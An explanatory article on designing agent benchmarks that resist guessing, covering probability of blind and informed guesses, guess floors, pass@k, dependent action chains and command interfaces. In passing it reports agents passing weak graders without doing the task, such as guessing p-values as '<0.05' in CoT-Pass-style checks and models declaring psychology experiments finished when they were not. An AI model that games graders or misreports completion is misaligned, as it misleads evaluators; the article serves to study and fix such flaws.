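# Making guessing infeasible in agent benchmarks: dependent action chains, open-ended generation and large search spaces

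## How likely is an agent to succeed by guessing?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI system acts in an environment over several steps and receives a score for the result. The task may be to repair a program, book a flight on a copy of an airline's website, or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Researchers use the scores to compare systems and judge what they can do. This only works if systems that lack the ability fail, but they can sometimes pass by guessing. On an exam with four options per question, for example, a person who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the answers right.

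Designers of agent benchmarks try to reduce that one-in-four chance to almost zero. They build tasks from many actions that depend on one another, make the agent write its own commands and answers instead of picking from a list, and choose problems with an enormous number of possible answers. Each method relies on a simple probability argument, but real benchmarks often violate its assumptions.

### A small task

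A customer of an online shop wants a refund for a pair of headphones. The agent receives her request and command-line access to the shop's computer. It has to read a log file in which an engineer left the database password, use the password to open the database, find the order number, and refund the order.

The log, the database and the refund tool make up the *environment*. Each command the agent sends is an *action*. *Feedback* is any sign from the environment, after an action, of whether the agent is closer to success, such as an "access denied" message or the prompt of an open database. The *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent saw and did in one attempt. At the end, a *grader*, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the agent completed the task. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out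 its actions.

Graders differ in what they check. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent says at the end from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the guide's refund task, one grader checks that the refund went through and another checks that the agent called the tool for verifying the customer's identity.

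A grader that checks only the final state cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of AgentBench, an older benchmark that grades its database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looked it up first. Asking for the number would use up turns, so guessing is usually the better strategy under this kind of scoring.

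### Blind guesses and other ways to pass

There are several ways to get the headphones refunded without doing what the designer had in mind:

- The agent types random characters as the password. This is a *blind guess*, a random choice among the available options that uses no knowledge of the task.
- It tries "admin", or the shop's name followed by the year, because people pick passwords like that. This is an *informed guess*. It draws on general knowledge or habit but ignores the evidence in the log.
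- It runs through order numbers one after another and reads the error messages until something works, which is trial and error.
- It remembers the solution from its training data, or finds it on the web.
- It refunds some other order, because the grader only checks that a refund exists.

A large search space by itself rules out only blind guessing. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so an agent that types them at random will almost certainly not find the right password. But if the password is "password", an agent that tries that word first will succeed immediately, however many other strings there are.

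Benchmark auditors tend to group several kinds of guessing together. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist after studying 17 widely used agent benchmarks. It includes minimising success by random guessing and making correct answers too complex for an agent to guess. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, count a task as vulnerable if random, heuristic or "semi-informed" guessing can pass it. That definition suits auditors, who want to know whether a task is broken. Designers need to treat each kind separately, because enlarging the answer space prevents random guessing but may not affect the other kinds.

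### The arithmetic of a blind guess

One blind guess among N equally likely options succeeds with probability 1/N. If a task takes L steps with b options at each step, and only one sequence of choices wins, the probability of guessing it is 1/b^L. With four options per step, that is 1 in 64 for three steps and about 1 in a million for ten.

An estimate of the chance of success by guessing has to count every winning sequence. If W of the b^L possible sequences end in success, the chance is W × b^−L. Suppose a task needs six different actions out of ten available ones. If the order is fixed, one sequence in a million wins. If the six actions work in any order, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 winning sequences, and the chance rises to about 1 in 1,400. In real tasks, winning sequences differ in length and the number of options changes from step to step, so the formula gives only a rough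 estimate. A designer who counts only the intended solution, and forgets detours, reorderings and harmless extra moves, will underestimate the chance that guessing succeeds.

Benchmark designers choose how small the chance of succeeding by guessing must be. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games, sets the limit at one win in 10,000 attempts for a player acting at random.

### Six steps, ten options

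If a task has six steps with ten options at each, only one of them right, an agent guessing at random completes the whole sequence with probability 10^−6, or one in a million. An agent that tried the sequences one by one without repeats, and got no feedback until the end of each attempt, would need about 500,000 attempts on average.

If the environment confirms each correct step and the agent keeps its progress, the agent can guess one step at a time. When it tries the ten options without repeating any, the right one is equally likely to come up on any try from the first to the tenth, so each step takes 5.5 tries on average. Six steps take 6 × 5.5 = 33 tries on average, and 60 in the worst case. Even an agent with no memory, which picks at random again after every failure, needs only ten tries per step on average, or 60 in total.

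The task still has a million possible sequences, but the agent now has to get only one step right at a time, so the guesses needed for each step add up instead of multiplying. In general, for L steps with b options each, the number of guesses falls from b^L to L × (b + 1)/2.

Sending the agent back to the start after each mistake does little to prevent guessing if the agent remembers which steps the environment has confirmed. The agent makes an average of 4.5 wrong choices per step, or 27 failed attempts over the six steps, and succeeds on the next attempt. Counting the replayed moves, it takes about 100 actions instead of 33. The agent has to search the full million possible sequences only if the environment hides whether each step was correct.

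The refund task leaks information in the same way, because a successful login confirms the password. An agent can therefore guess the password and the order number separately. Once it has got into the database, the 209 billion possible passwords no longer add to the search. If the shop has 5,000 orders and the refund tool rejects wrong ones without penalty, the agent can find the right order in about 2,500 tries on average.

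### When some options are likelier than others

The calculations so far assume that all options are equally likely, which is almost never true for a language model because it has learned how passwords, file names and commands usually look. Suppose these patterns alone lead the model to the right option 70% of the time at each step of the six-step task. A single attempt with no feedback then has about a 12% chance of success (0.7^6), compared with one in a million if the options were equally likely.

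The mathematics of guessing with uneven odds comes from codebreaking. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, a paper one page long, considered a codebreaker who has narrowed down the possible keys and must now try them one at a time. The best strategy is to try them in order of decreasing probability. If p₁ is the chance of the likeliest value, p₂ of the next, and so on, the expected number of guesses is

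E[G] = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

With four equally likely options this gives 2.5 guesses. If the chances are 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, it gives 1.85.

If prior knowledge puts 20% probability on one of a million candidate answers and spreads the other 80% evenly, an agent that tries the most likely answer first will be right on its first guess 20% of the time, even though the expected number of guesses is about 400,000. The average is large because in the other 80% of cases the agent faces a search through nearly a million values. The length of that search doesn't matter for a benchmark, because the agent will give up or run out of budget long before finishing.

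Massey asked whether entropy can stand in for the number of guesses. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a million equally likely options have about 20 bits. He proved that when the entropy H is above 2 bits, the expected number of guesses is at least ¼ × 2^H + 1. He also proved that entropy gives no useful upper bound. His counterexample has the same shape as the 20% case, with one very likely value followed by a long tail of equally unlikely ones. As the tail grows longer and thinner, the entropy shrinks towards zero while the expected number of guesses stays the same.

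In benchmark design, entropy can make guessing look much harder than it is. If one of a million equally likely candidates is instead given a 20% probability, entropy falls from 19.9 bits to about 16.7, roughly the same as cutting the list to a tenth. But the chance of a correct first guess rises 200,000-fold. Neither entropy nor the average number of guesses shows how large this increase is. A better measure is the combined probability of the k most likely answers, where k is the number of tries the agent gets.

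The CORE-Bench benchmark asks agents to rerun the code behind published research papers and report particular results, which its grader checks for an exact match. Mohl and colleagues used AI models to scan trajectories for flaws, then had people check the flagged ones. They found that the realistic answer space was often tiny, even though an answer could in principle be any string. Some questions asked for a label, an axis or a colour from a plot. In other cases, models gave a p-value as "<0.05" without doing the task and were right, because scientific papers usually report p-values that way.

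### Measuring the guess floor

The *guess floor* is the score an agent can expect from a stated guessing strategy alone. If there are few enough options to count, it can be calculated with a formula. For most agent tasks, nobody can count the winning sequences, so the practical way to measure the floor is to build an agent that guesses and run it.

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, did this for ten psychology experiments that agents complete in a web browser. Their random agent contains no language model and presses a random valid key on every trial. They ran it ten times per experiment and scored the hundred sessions exactly as they scored the models. On accuracy the random agent got 0.159, against an average of 0.345 for four inexpensive models. On a second scale, which checks for the patterns that people's data reliably show in these experiments, it got 0.184 against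 0.490. (Part of that 0.184 probably comes from partial credit. A pattern that points in the expected direction without reaching statistical significance earns half a point, and random data will often do that.)

On the third measure, completion, the random agent scored a perfect 1.000 and the best model scored 0.936, so the random agent would have ranked first if the benchmark had scored only completion. A script that presses a key whenever the page asks for one always reaches the end, whereas the models often declared the experiment finished when it wasn't.

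A random agent's score means different things in different environments. Since work by Mnih and colleagues in 2015, researchers on game-playing agents have often scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that random actions leave the world almost unchanged in Minecraft but could do serious damage in other environments, so a score of 0 can represent harmless behavior on one test and destructive behavior on another. Random play is also not always the best strategy for an agent that lacks the ability being tested. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A more useful floor to report is the highest score that any simple strategy reaches.

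Given a floor, there is a standard correction. Suppose an agent knows how to do a fraction K of the tasks and guesses on the rest, with success rate g. Its score is s = K + (1 − K) × g. Solving for K gives

K = (s − g)/(1 − g).

A score equal to the floor becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1. This correction matters when a benchmark mixes question formats, as *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, does. Random answering yields a raw score of 0.5 on its true-or-false items, so that score becomes 0, while a raw 0.5 on questions with four options becomes 0.33. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests understanding of audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. *STEER-ME* (2025), on microeconomics, uses a rule familiar from school exams. It gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(N − 1) for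 a wrong one, where N is the number of options. If N is the same for every question, the average score is the same as under the formula.

The correction can also reveal a flawed question. *FactoryBench* ran a baseline without a language model, which should score near zero after correction. It did on the first two levels of the test (+4.3% and −0.2%), but it scored +6.2% on the third because one question template accepted answers within too wide a margin.

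The formula's weak point is its assumption that an agent either knows the answer or guesses blindly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) states this assumption explicitly before deriving a result from it. Real agents often have partial knowledge. An agent that can rule out two of four options and then picks at random scores 0.5, which the formula treats as full knowledge of a third of the questions. This doesn't matter for most agent benchmarks, because with a guessing floor of, say, one in a million, the correction changes almost nothing. But the floor has to be calculated from the guesses the agent actually makes and the number of attempts it gets.

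### Many attempts

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 10% for 1,000 tries and 63% for 10,000. An agent that doesn't repeat failed guesses does better if the right answer stays the same. With 10,000 equally likely answers, it is certain to succeed within 10,000 tries.

Benchmarks do allow many attempts. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers usually estimate it by running more than k attempts, counting the successes, and computing the chance that a random k of those attempts include at least one success. One success in ten attempts, with k = 5, gives 50%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the formula above gives 41% instead, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirmed by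 simulation that this shortcut is biased.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes, so it raises the chance of passing by guessing as well as by skill. Mohl and colleagues found a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent must write a program that outputs a single digit. A program that always prints the same digit has a 10% chance of passing. One model tried this and failed. If each attempt guesses independently, the chance that at least one passes is 41% over five attempts and 97% over 32.

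In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue that correct guesses have misled researchers about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Several groups had compared models before and after such training. The trained model did better with few attempts per problem, but the original model overtook it with very many, which looked like evidence that training had narrowed what the model could do. On one set of probability problems, a 7-billion-parameter model without this training solved everything when given 8,192 attempts per problem. The whole test set contained only 30 different answers, so a blind guesser choosing among them would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in a hundred attempts.

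That shows the 100% is not evidence of reasoning, but it doesn't prove the model was guessing. The model may have reasoned correctly once in a thousand attempts, which would produce the same curve of success against attempts. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the successful attempts. A variant of the measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an answer only if the written reasoning is also correct.

They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Across five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training material, the untrained model solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths. The best trained version solved 34% and 23% at the same thresholds. Cover@τ excludes guessers only if τ is above the success rate expected from guessing. A τ of one fifth is therefore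 high enough when a guesser has 30 values to choose from, but too low for a four-option quiz, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

As a precaution against guessing, *ProxyThinker* (2025) and *INFUSER* (2026) leave out multiple-choice questions when they measure pass@k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead recommends keeping k between 2 and 32. That range is reasonable for open-ended maths but, as the Terminal-Bench digit shows, far too high for a task that an agent can solve 10% of the time by guessing.

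A benchmark can also make guessing less likely to succeed by repeating each task and requiring success every time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that random guessing has about a 1 in 10 million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten. This requirement also lowers the scores of agents that can do a task but not consistently. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts passes three in a row only 42% of the time.

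### Retrying with a check

An agent that can test its own answers gains more from repeated attempts because it can stop when an answer passes. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured this gain in *AI Agents That Matter* using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each with a few example tests in its description. Their "retry" agent asked GPT-4 for a program, ran the example tests, and asked again if a test failed, up to five times. Their "warming" variant also raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, with each retry. They compared both with three much more elaborate published agents. LATS explores alternative programs as branches of a tree, Reflexion has the model write down why its last attempt failed, and LDB steps through the program to debug it.

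| Agent (all using GPT-4) | Problems solved, mean of five runs | Cost of a run in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | 1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | 2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | 2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | 134.50 |
| LDB | 93.3% | 6.36 |

Plain retrying beat Reflexion and LATS, neither of which did better than a single attempt. Warming matched the best version of LDB at well under half the cost.

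The work appeared in a journal in May 2025, but the runs date from April 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. HumanEval was also nearly solved. A single attempt at each problem left only about 17 unsolved, so the differences in the table come down to a handful of problems. The table is therefore a poor guide to what elaborate agent designs add today, and Kapoor and colleagues mention that o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat an older model with retries even when both used the same amount of compute. Their objection to how people were reading results still holds. Developers credited planning and reflection for gains that a loop of five tries could produce, and none of the papers behind the three agents had run that loop for comparison.

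GPT-4 solved nine in ten problems on its first attempt, so its retries came from a model that was usually right and were not blind guesses. Retrying can also help a model that is nearly always wrong. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, went from solving close to 0% of problems to over 15% with a thousand retries per problem, and to over 30% with a million.

If the check is imperfect, there is a limit to how much an agent can gain from retrying. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of producing a correct program that passes the tests and a 5% chance of producing a wrong program that passes (a false pass). If the agent stops at the first program that passes, that program has a two-in-three chance of being correct, however many tries are allowed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by letting models retry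 against HumanEval's ordinary tests, then running a much larger hidden set on the programs that passed. Weaker models produced more false passes, and some could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger model with any number of tries. When a false pass was penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten. The limit was visible only because the hidden tests were stricter than the ones the models could run. If a benchmark grades with the same tests that the agent retries against, every false pass counts as a success, and the score keeps rising with the number of tries.

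## When does a chain of dependent actions rule out guessing?

A *dependent chain* is a sequence of actions in which each step after the first needs a state or information that only an earlier step produces. A task can be long without being a dependent chain. For example, twenty unrelated chores, such as watering the plants and posting a letter, make a long task, but no chore depends on another.

The difference matters when an agent acts at random. Suppose a control panel has twenty buttons, one per chore, and pressing a button twice does no harm. An agent pressing buttons at random finishes all twenty chores after 72 presses on average. If the chores have to happen in a fixed order, and a button pressed too early does nothing, the average rises to 400 presses, which is still very few. If every wrong press also sends the agent back to the start, the average becomes about 10^26 presses. But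 an agent that remembers the result of each press needs only about 700, because it can find each step separately, as in the six-step task.

### State and information

A step can depend on the state of the environment. For example, a locked door stays shut until the agent has the key, whatever the agent knows. A step can also depend on information. A keypad would accept the right code at any time, but the agent doesn't know the code until it reads the file that contains it.

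An agent can't skip a step that depends on state, but it may get through by accident. If it picks up every object it sees and tries each one on every door, it will open the door without working anything out. When a step depends on information, such as a twelve-digit code stored in a file, an agent won't find the code by accident, but it can skip reading the file if it already knows the code or can guess it. The refund task from the previous section has both kinds of dependence, because the password is information and the open database is a state that the password produces.

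An agent may also need information long after finding it. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, human players took an average of 251 actions between seeing a clue and using it.

### The easiest accepted route

Suppose the shop's refund tool runs without an open database, and order numbers have four digits. The agent can then skip the log, the password and the database, and guess from 10,000 possible order numbers. If the grader also accepts a refund of any valid order, and the shop has 5,000 orders, half of all guesses pass.

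The easiest route the grader accepts determines how well a chain protects against guessing. Making the intended route longer doesn't help if a short one stays open, and it can make things worse. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a test of questions that take several steps of reading to answer, shows why with a short calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p when it has the answers to the earlier steps, it completes a chain of k steps with probability at most p^k. If it can also answer the last step without any of the earlier answers, with probability r, then skipping to the end succeeds with probability r, however long the chain is.

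With p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, a model that does every step of a six-step chain succeeds 53% of the time, slightly more often than one that skips to the end. At seven steps its chance falls to 48%, so skipping works better, and the advantage of skipping grows with each further step.

The answer format can also let an agent skip the chain. *AgentHop* (2026) tests agents on chains of citations between scientific papers, but it presents each correct answer with three wrong ones. A random guess therefore succeeds a quarter of the time, however long the chain is.

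### What a chain needs

For a chain to rule out guessing, four things have to be true:

- No action outside the chain leads to a pass. The refund tool has to refuse to run until the agent has opened the database.
- The information appears nowhere before the step that should reveal it. If the customer quotes her order number in her message, the agent doesn't need to look it up.
- The grader gives no credit for steps an agent could leave out. A point for opening the log is worthless as evidence if the agent can finish without the log.
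- The environment doesn't let the agent test each link cheaply on its own. Otherwise the guesses add up instead of multiplying, as in the six-step example.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in realistic software, because a login, for example, reveals whether a guess was right. A designer who can't hide that feedback can limit the number of tries or give each step a large search space.

The designer can easily test the first two conditions by breaking a link on purpose. They delete the password from the log, run the agent, and see whether the refund still goes through. If it does, the refund didn't depend on reading the log. Much of the research below uses some version of this test.

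### Building a chain from a finished solution

One way to build such a task is to start from a complete solution and remove parts of it, which guarantees that the task can be solved. *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with course timetables, meal plans, travel itineraries and three similar kinds of schedule. A program fills a grid of five rows and seven columns, writes rules that the full grid satisfies, and blanks out some of the cells. The agent has to refill these *hidden slots*, choosing from 25 candidates for each. Some rules apply to a single slot (this course may cost at most 460) and others to the whole grid (all the courses together may cost at most 10,895).

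The number of hidden slots sets the length of the task, and the number of *decoys* sets its difficulty. A decoy satisfies the rules for its own slot but breaks a rule for the whole grid once the agent has filled the other slots correctly. Where possible, the program picks decoys that break no rule until the agent fills later slots. Yang and colleagues describe a range of 1 to 17 hidden slots and 0 to 10 decoys, though their reported runs go up to 21 slots and 25 decoys.

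Without decoys, the task is again a list of unrelated chores, because the agent can solve each slot separately and more slots only mean more work. One of the agent's tools reports whether an item satisfies the rules for its slot, so the agent could try candidates until one passes. That would take 13 tries per slot on average, or 273 for 21 slots, even though the grid has about 2 × 10^29 possible combinations.

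Decoys make the choices depend on one another. In one example, a grid with five hidden slots has 7, 5, 2 and 1 decoys in four of them. Once the agent has thrown out every candidate that breaks a rule for its own slot, 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations remain, and only one satisfies the whole grid. An agent that filters well and then guesses has a 1 in 288 chance. Counting raw candidates would have suggested 1 in 10 million. (The agent can also ask whether the whole grid is valid, but it has a limited budget for these checks, and the answer is only yes or no.)

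Yang and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models on 324 tasks. The largest, Qwen3.5-397B, solved 84.9%. Smaller models in the same family solved 74.7% at 27 billion parameters, 46.0% at 9 billion and 0.6% at 0.8 billion. Each score corresponds to a whole number of solved tasks, which is consistent with all-or-nothing grading.

The smallest model solved two of the 324 tasks (0.6%), about as many as blind guessing would. An agent picking at random from 25 candidates would solve about two of the 54 tasks that have only one hidden slot, and would almost never solve any of the others. Removing those 54 tasks, the shortest in the benchmark, would therefore bring the score expected from guessing close to zero.

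### Escape rooms

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds its chains from online escape-room games rewritten as text. The agent can move between scenes, click on things, use a tool on an object, enter text, or combine two tools into a new one. A perfect player needs about 108 actions on average, and at least 40 of them are bottlenecks that every successful player must pass. An agent that makes no progress for 50 actions in a row receives a hint, so every game eventually ends.

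Twelve models made 15% progress on average before their first hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 29%, and people averaged 60%. The 15% measures how far the models got before their first run of 50 actions without progress, so it may understate how much of a game they could finish unaided with more time. The models date from 2024, several generations ago, so the 15% is a poor guide to how current agents would do.

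The hints are more informative about guessing, because they show which steps the agents couldn't complete on their own. GPT-4o needed a hint for 9% of the tools it had to collect but for 24% of the key steps. Qian and colleagues think models often collect tools by exploring at random, which can work even when actions depend on the game's state. Typing and combining tools needed the most hints relative to how often the games required them. An agent could type far too many different things for random input to work. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters behaved almost randomly and needed hints for more than 95% of the key steps, even in the easiest games, so the chain did stop guessing for those steps, at least.

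### Two-step questions that need one step

Much of the evidence that agents can skip a chain comes from older work on reading comprehension. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, contains questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The model receives both, along with eight irrelevant paragraphs called distractors.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that couldn't combine information from different paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately and gave the answer from the one that looked most likely to contain it. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100. The best published system at the time scored about 70.

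One question asked for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. The model was meant to read about the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then look up the bonobo's former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal, so the model could go straight to that paragraph.

People could also skip steps. On 200 questions, they scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example, and 26 contained more detail than people needed to find the answer.

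Distractors chosen to fool one model may only work until someone trains another model on them. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that were especially likely to mislead their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but it recovered to 60 after they retrained it on similar distractors.

This showed that a model could do well without connecting the paragraphs, but not whether ordinary models were doing so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test for this *disconnected reasoning*. They ask a model the same question twice, removing a different one of the two necessary facts each time, and take the answer the model is more confident in. The model never sees both facts together, so a correct answer didn't come from connecting them.

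XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points were left after subtracting what it could get by disconnected reasoning. A much simpler and older model had about as many points left, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from getting better at answering without connecting the facts. The test wrongly counts a model's reasoning as disconnected if the model had already memorized the missing fact and used it properly. This matters more for today's models, which have memorized far more than XLNet had.

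### Building questions that can't be skipped

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi and colleagues tried to fix the problem while constructing the dataset. They started with simple questions whose answers were known and joined them when the answer to one appeared in the next. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

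A pair of questions was discarded if trained models could mostly answer the second question with the linking name removed. Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions survived this test. The first question also had to be hard to answer without its paragraph. Surviving pairs went into chains of two to four steps, and each question came with 20 paragraphs, including distractors chosen to be hard to tell from the useful ones.

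| Answer score (F1) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

2WikiMultihopQA is a 2020 dataset with questions generated from hand-written rules. The table shows how much harder MuSiQue is to shortcut, although 37.8 is still a high score for a model that never sees a complete chain. The filter accounts for part of the improvement. In a version built without it, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. Keeping the simple questions, answers and paragraphs used in training out of the test had an even larger effect. When Trivedi and colleagues split the questions at random instead, the same model scored 85.1.

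The scores on longer chains also suggest that some skipping remained. A model that worked through the steps one at a time scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions, roughly the decline expected if each step adds a chance of error. Another model, which read everything at once, scored around 42 at every length. The r in the earlier formula would produce this kind of flat score. Longer questions may also contain more clues, so the flat score doesn't prove skipping, but it is a good reason to break some links and check whether the model still answers correctly.

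### Search agents

Models now usually have to find the paragraphs themselves by searching a collection of documents or the web, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue are still used to test this. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) tested a search agent on 5,000 HotpotQA questions and found no measurable improvement from longer loops of searching and reasoning. That fits with Min and colleagues' finding, although a two-step question leaves little for a long loop to do.

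Some agents are designed to guess. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), when six searches have failed on a MuSiQue question, the agent asks its language model to guess the answer and then searches for that guess. It accepts an answer only after several checks, including whether the answer is consistent with the evidence collected for the earlier steps. But because the search can start from a guess, a correct final answer doesn't show that the agent found each link from the one before.

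The wording of a question can also reveal the route. A question about the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer, shows the agent which pages to visit and in what order. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark in which the question is only who Kane Cornes's father is. The agent searches a modified copy of Wikipedia in which each name along the chain stays masked until the agent has visited the page before it. This turns a dependence on information into a dependence on state, because searching for the next name fails until the agent has reached the right page.

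To check that every link was necessary, the designers gave a language model each question with no evidence, with all the evidence, and with each piece removed in turn. They kept a question only if the model needed every piece to answer it. People then reviewed the remaining questions and kept 200. Of the 25 models tested, o3-Pro scored highest, at 56.0%.

Even here, models answered some questions correctly without completing the chain. For each question, WebDetective records whether the model had enough evidence to answer, counting both the pages it visited and the facts it could recall when asked directly. GPT-OSS-120B had enough evidence for 16% of the questions but answered 24% correctly. By this measure, at least a third of its correct answers lacked sufficient evidence.

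One likely reason is that the result of the necessity check depends on which model runs it. WebDetective used Qwen3-235B, and another model may have learned facts that Qwen3-235B didn't. The filter in MuSiQue has the same limitation, since it relied on models from around 2020. A later model may be able to skip steps that an earlier one couldn't, so designers need to repeat these checks as models improve.

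*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested MiniMax M2.5 on another search benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, after removing every document that supported the correct answers. The model solved 8.0% of the questions in up to four attempts, but it had solved 44.5% without a search tool. It could evidently answer many questions without following the chain of searches, and irrelevant search results made it miss questions it could otherwise answer.

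A lookup is harder to skip when it returns an arbitrary value. In *The Library Theorem* (2026), a model was asked to look up entries in a large indexed store. When the entries were encyclopedia text, it often answered from memory without reading the right page, and its accuracy fell to 27% with 200 entries. When the entries were numbers with no outside meaning, it had to read the page, and it got every answer right with 500 entries.

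Most evaluations wouldn't show how an agent reached its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of search agents, points out that scoring only the final answer leaves the search unobserved. Some tests examine each step, but few researchers outside evaluation work use them.

### Partial credit

Scoring each step would also help when every agent fails the full task. In *FlashAdventure*, the best agents finished only two of the 34 games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the same harness, finished none, but they differed slightly in how many *milestones* (intermediate goals a player has to reach) they completed, with 4.6% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Claude.

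Partial credit makes the early steps guessable again. In the six-step task with ten options per step, a single blind attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of earning full marks. If the grader instead gives a sixth of the marks for each correct step, as long as all the earlier steps were right, a blind attempt scores 1.9% on average. If the grader marks every step independently, the average is 10%, the same as for a one-step task. An agent that can retry the first step until it works is sure of a sixth of the marks within ten tries.

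EscapeBench has this problem because its measure of progress counts collected tools as well as key steps. Some of the 15% may come from tools that models picked up by clicking on everything.

*FlashAdventure* uses only milestones that a player must reach to finish the story, and it hides the milestone score from agents so they can't use it as feedback. For many of the games, the grader checks milestones in order and stops at the first one the agent has missed, so an agent gets no credit for reaching a later one by luck. An agent can still reach the first milestone by luck, and with an average of 6.7 milestones per game, that one makes up about 15% of a game's milestones. Scores of 4.6% and 6.6% are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many milestones an agent would reach by clicking at random.

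## What changes when the agent writes its own commands instead of choosing from a list?

The chance of guessing a whole chain of actions correctly depends on how many options the agent has at each step, and that number depends on the interface. An agent may pick from a menu of actions, fill in the blanks of a template, or write its own commands. The same task can offer nine options at each step with one interface and billions with another.

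Researchers have tried all three on text adventures. In these games the player reads a description of a place and types short commands such as "open mailbox", which the game's parser interprets or rejects. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, software that lets AI agents play dozens of text adventures written for people, including *Zork*, a classic from the early 1980s.

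### One room, three interfaces

Early in *Zork* the player comes to a living room with a trophy case, a sword, a lantern, a large rug and a door nailed shut. The rug covers a trap door. To reach the cellar, which is worth 25 of the game's 350 points, the player has to push the rug aside, open the trap door and go down.

With a *menu*, the agent chooses from nine commands in this room, including "push rug", "take all", "east" and "throw leaflet at lantern". After it moves the rug, the menu again has nine commands, including "open cover". After it opens the trap door, the menu has ten, including "down". An agent picking at random chooses "push rug", "open cover" and "down" in a row with probability 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/10, or 1 in 810.

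With *templates*, the agent picks a pattern such as "put ___ in ___" and fills the blanks with words the parser recognizes. *Zork* has 237 templates with up to two blanks each, and a vocabulary of 697 words. That gives 237 × 697 × 697, or about 115 million commands.

With *free text*, the agent types the words itself. A vocabulary of 697 words allows 697^4, or about 236 billion, four-word sequences. Hausknecht and colleagues give 240 billion, which is the figure for 700 words.

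Both totals are calculated correctly, but they overstate how hard it is to guess the command that matters here. "Push rug" is one of only 697², or 485,809, two-word commands. The template total treats every template as if it had two blanks, but "push rug" needs only one. Filling one blank in each template gives at most 237 × 697, or 165,189 commands. Templates therefore shrink the search about threefold for this step, compared with about two thousandfold for four-word commands.

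Free text is still a strong defence against a random typist. Even one who somehow knew how many words each command needed would get through the three steps about once in 160 trillion attempts, compared with once in 810 from the menu. (Synonyms improve the odds a little. "Move rug" also works, for example.)

### What a menu gives away

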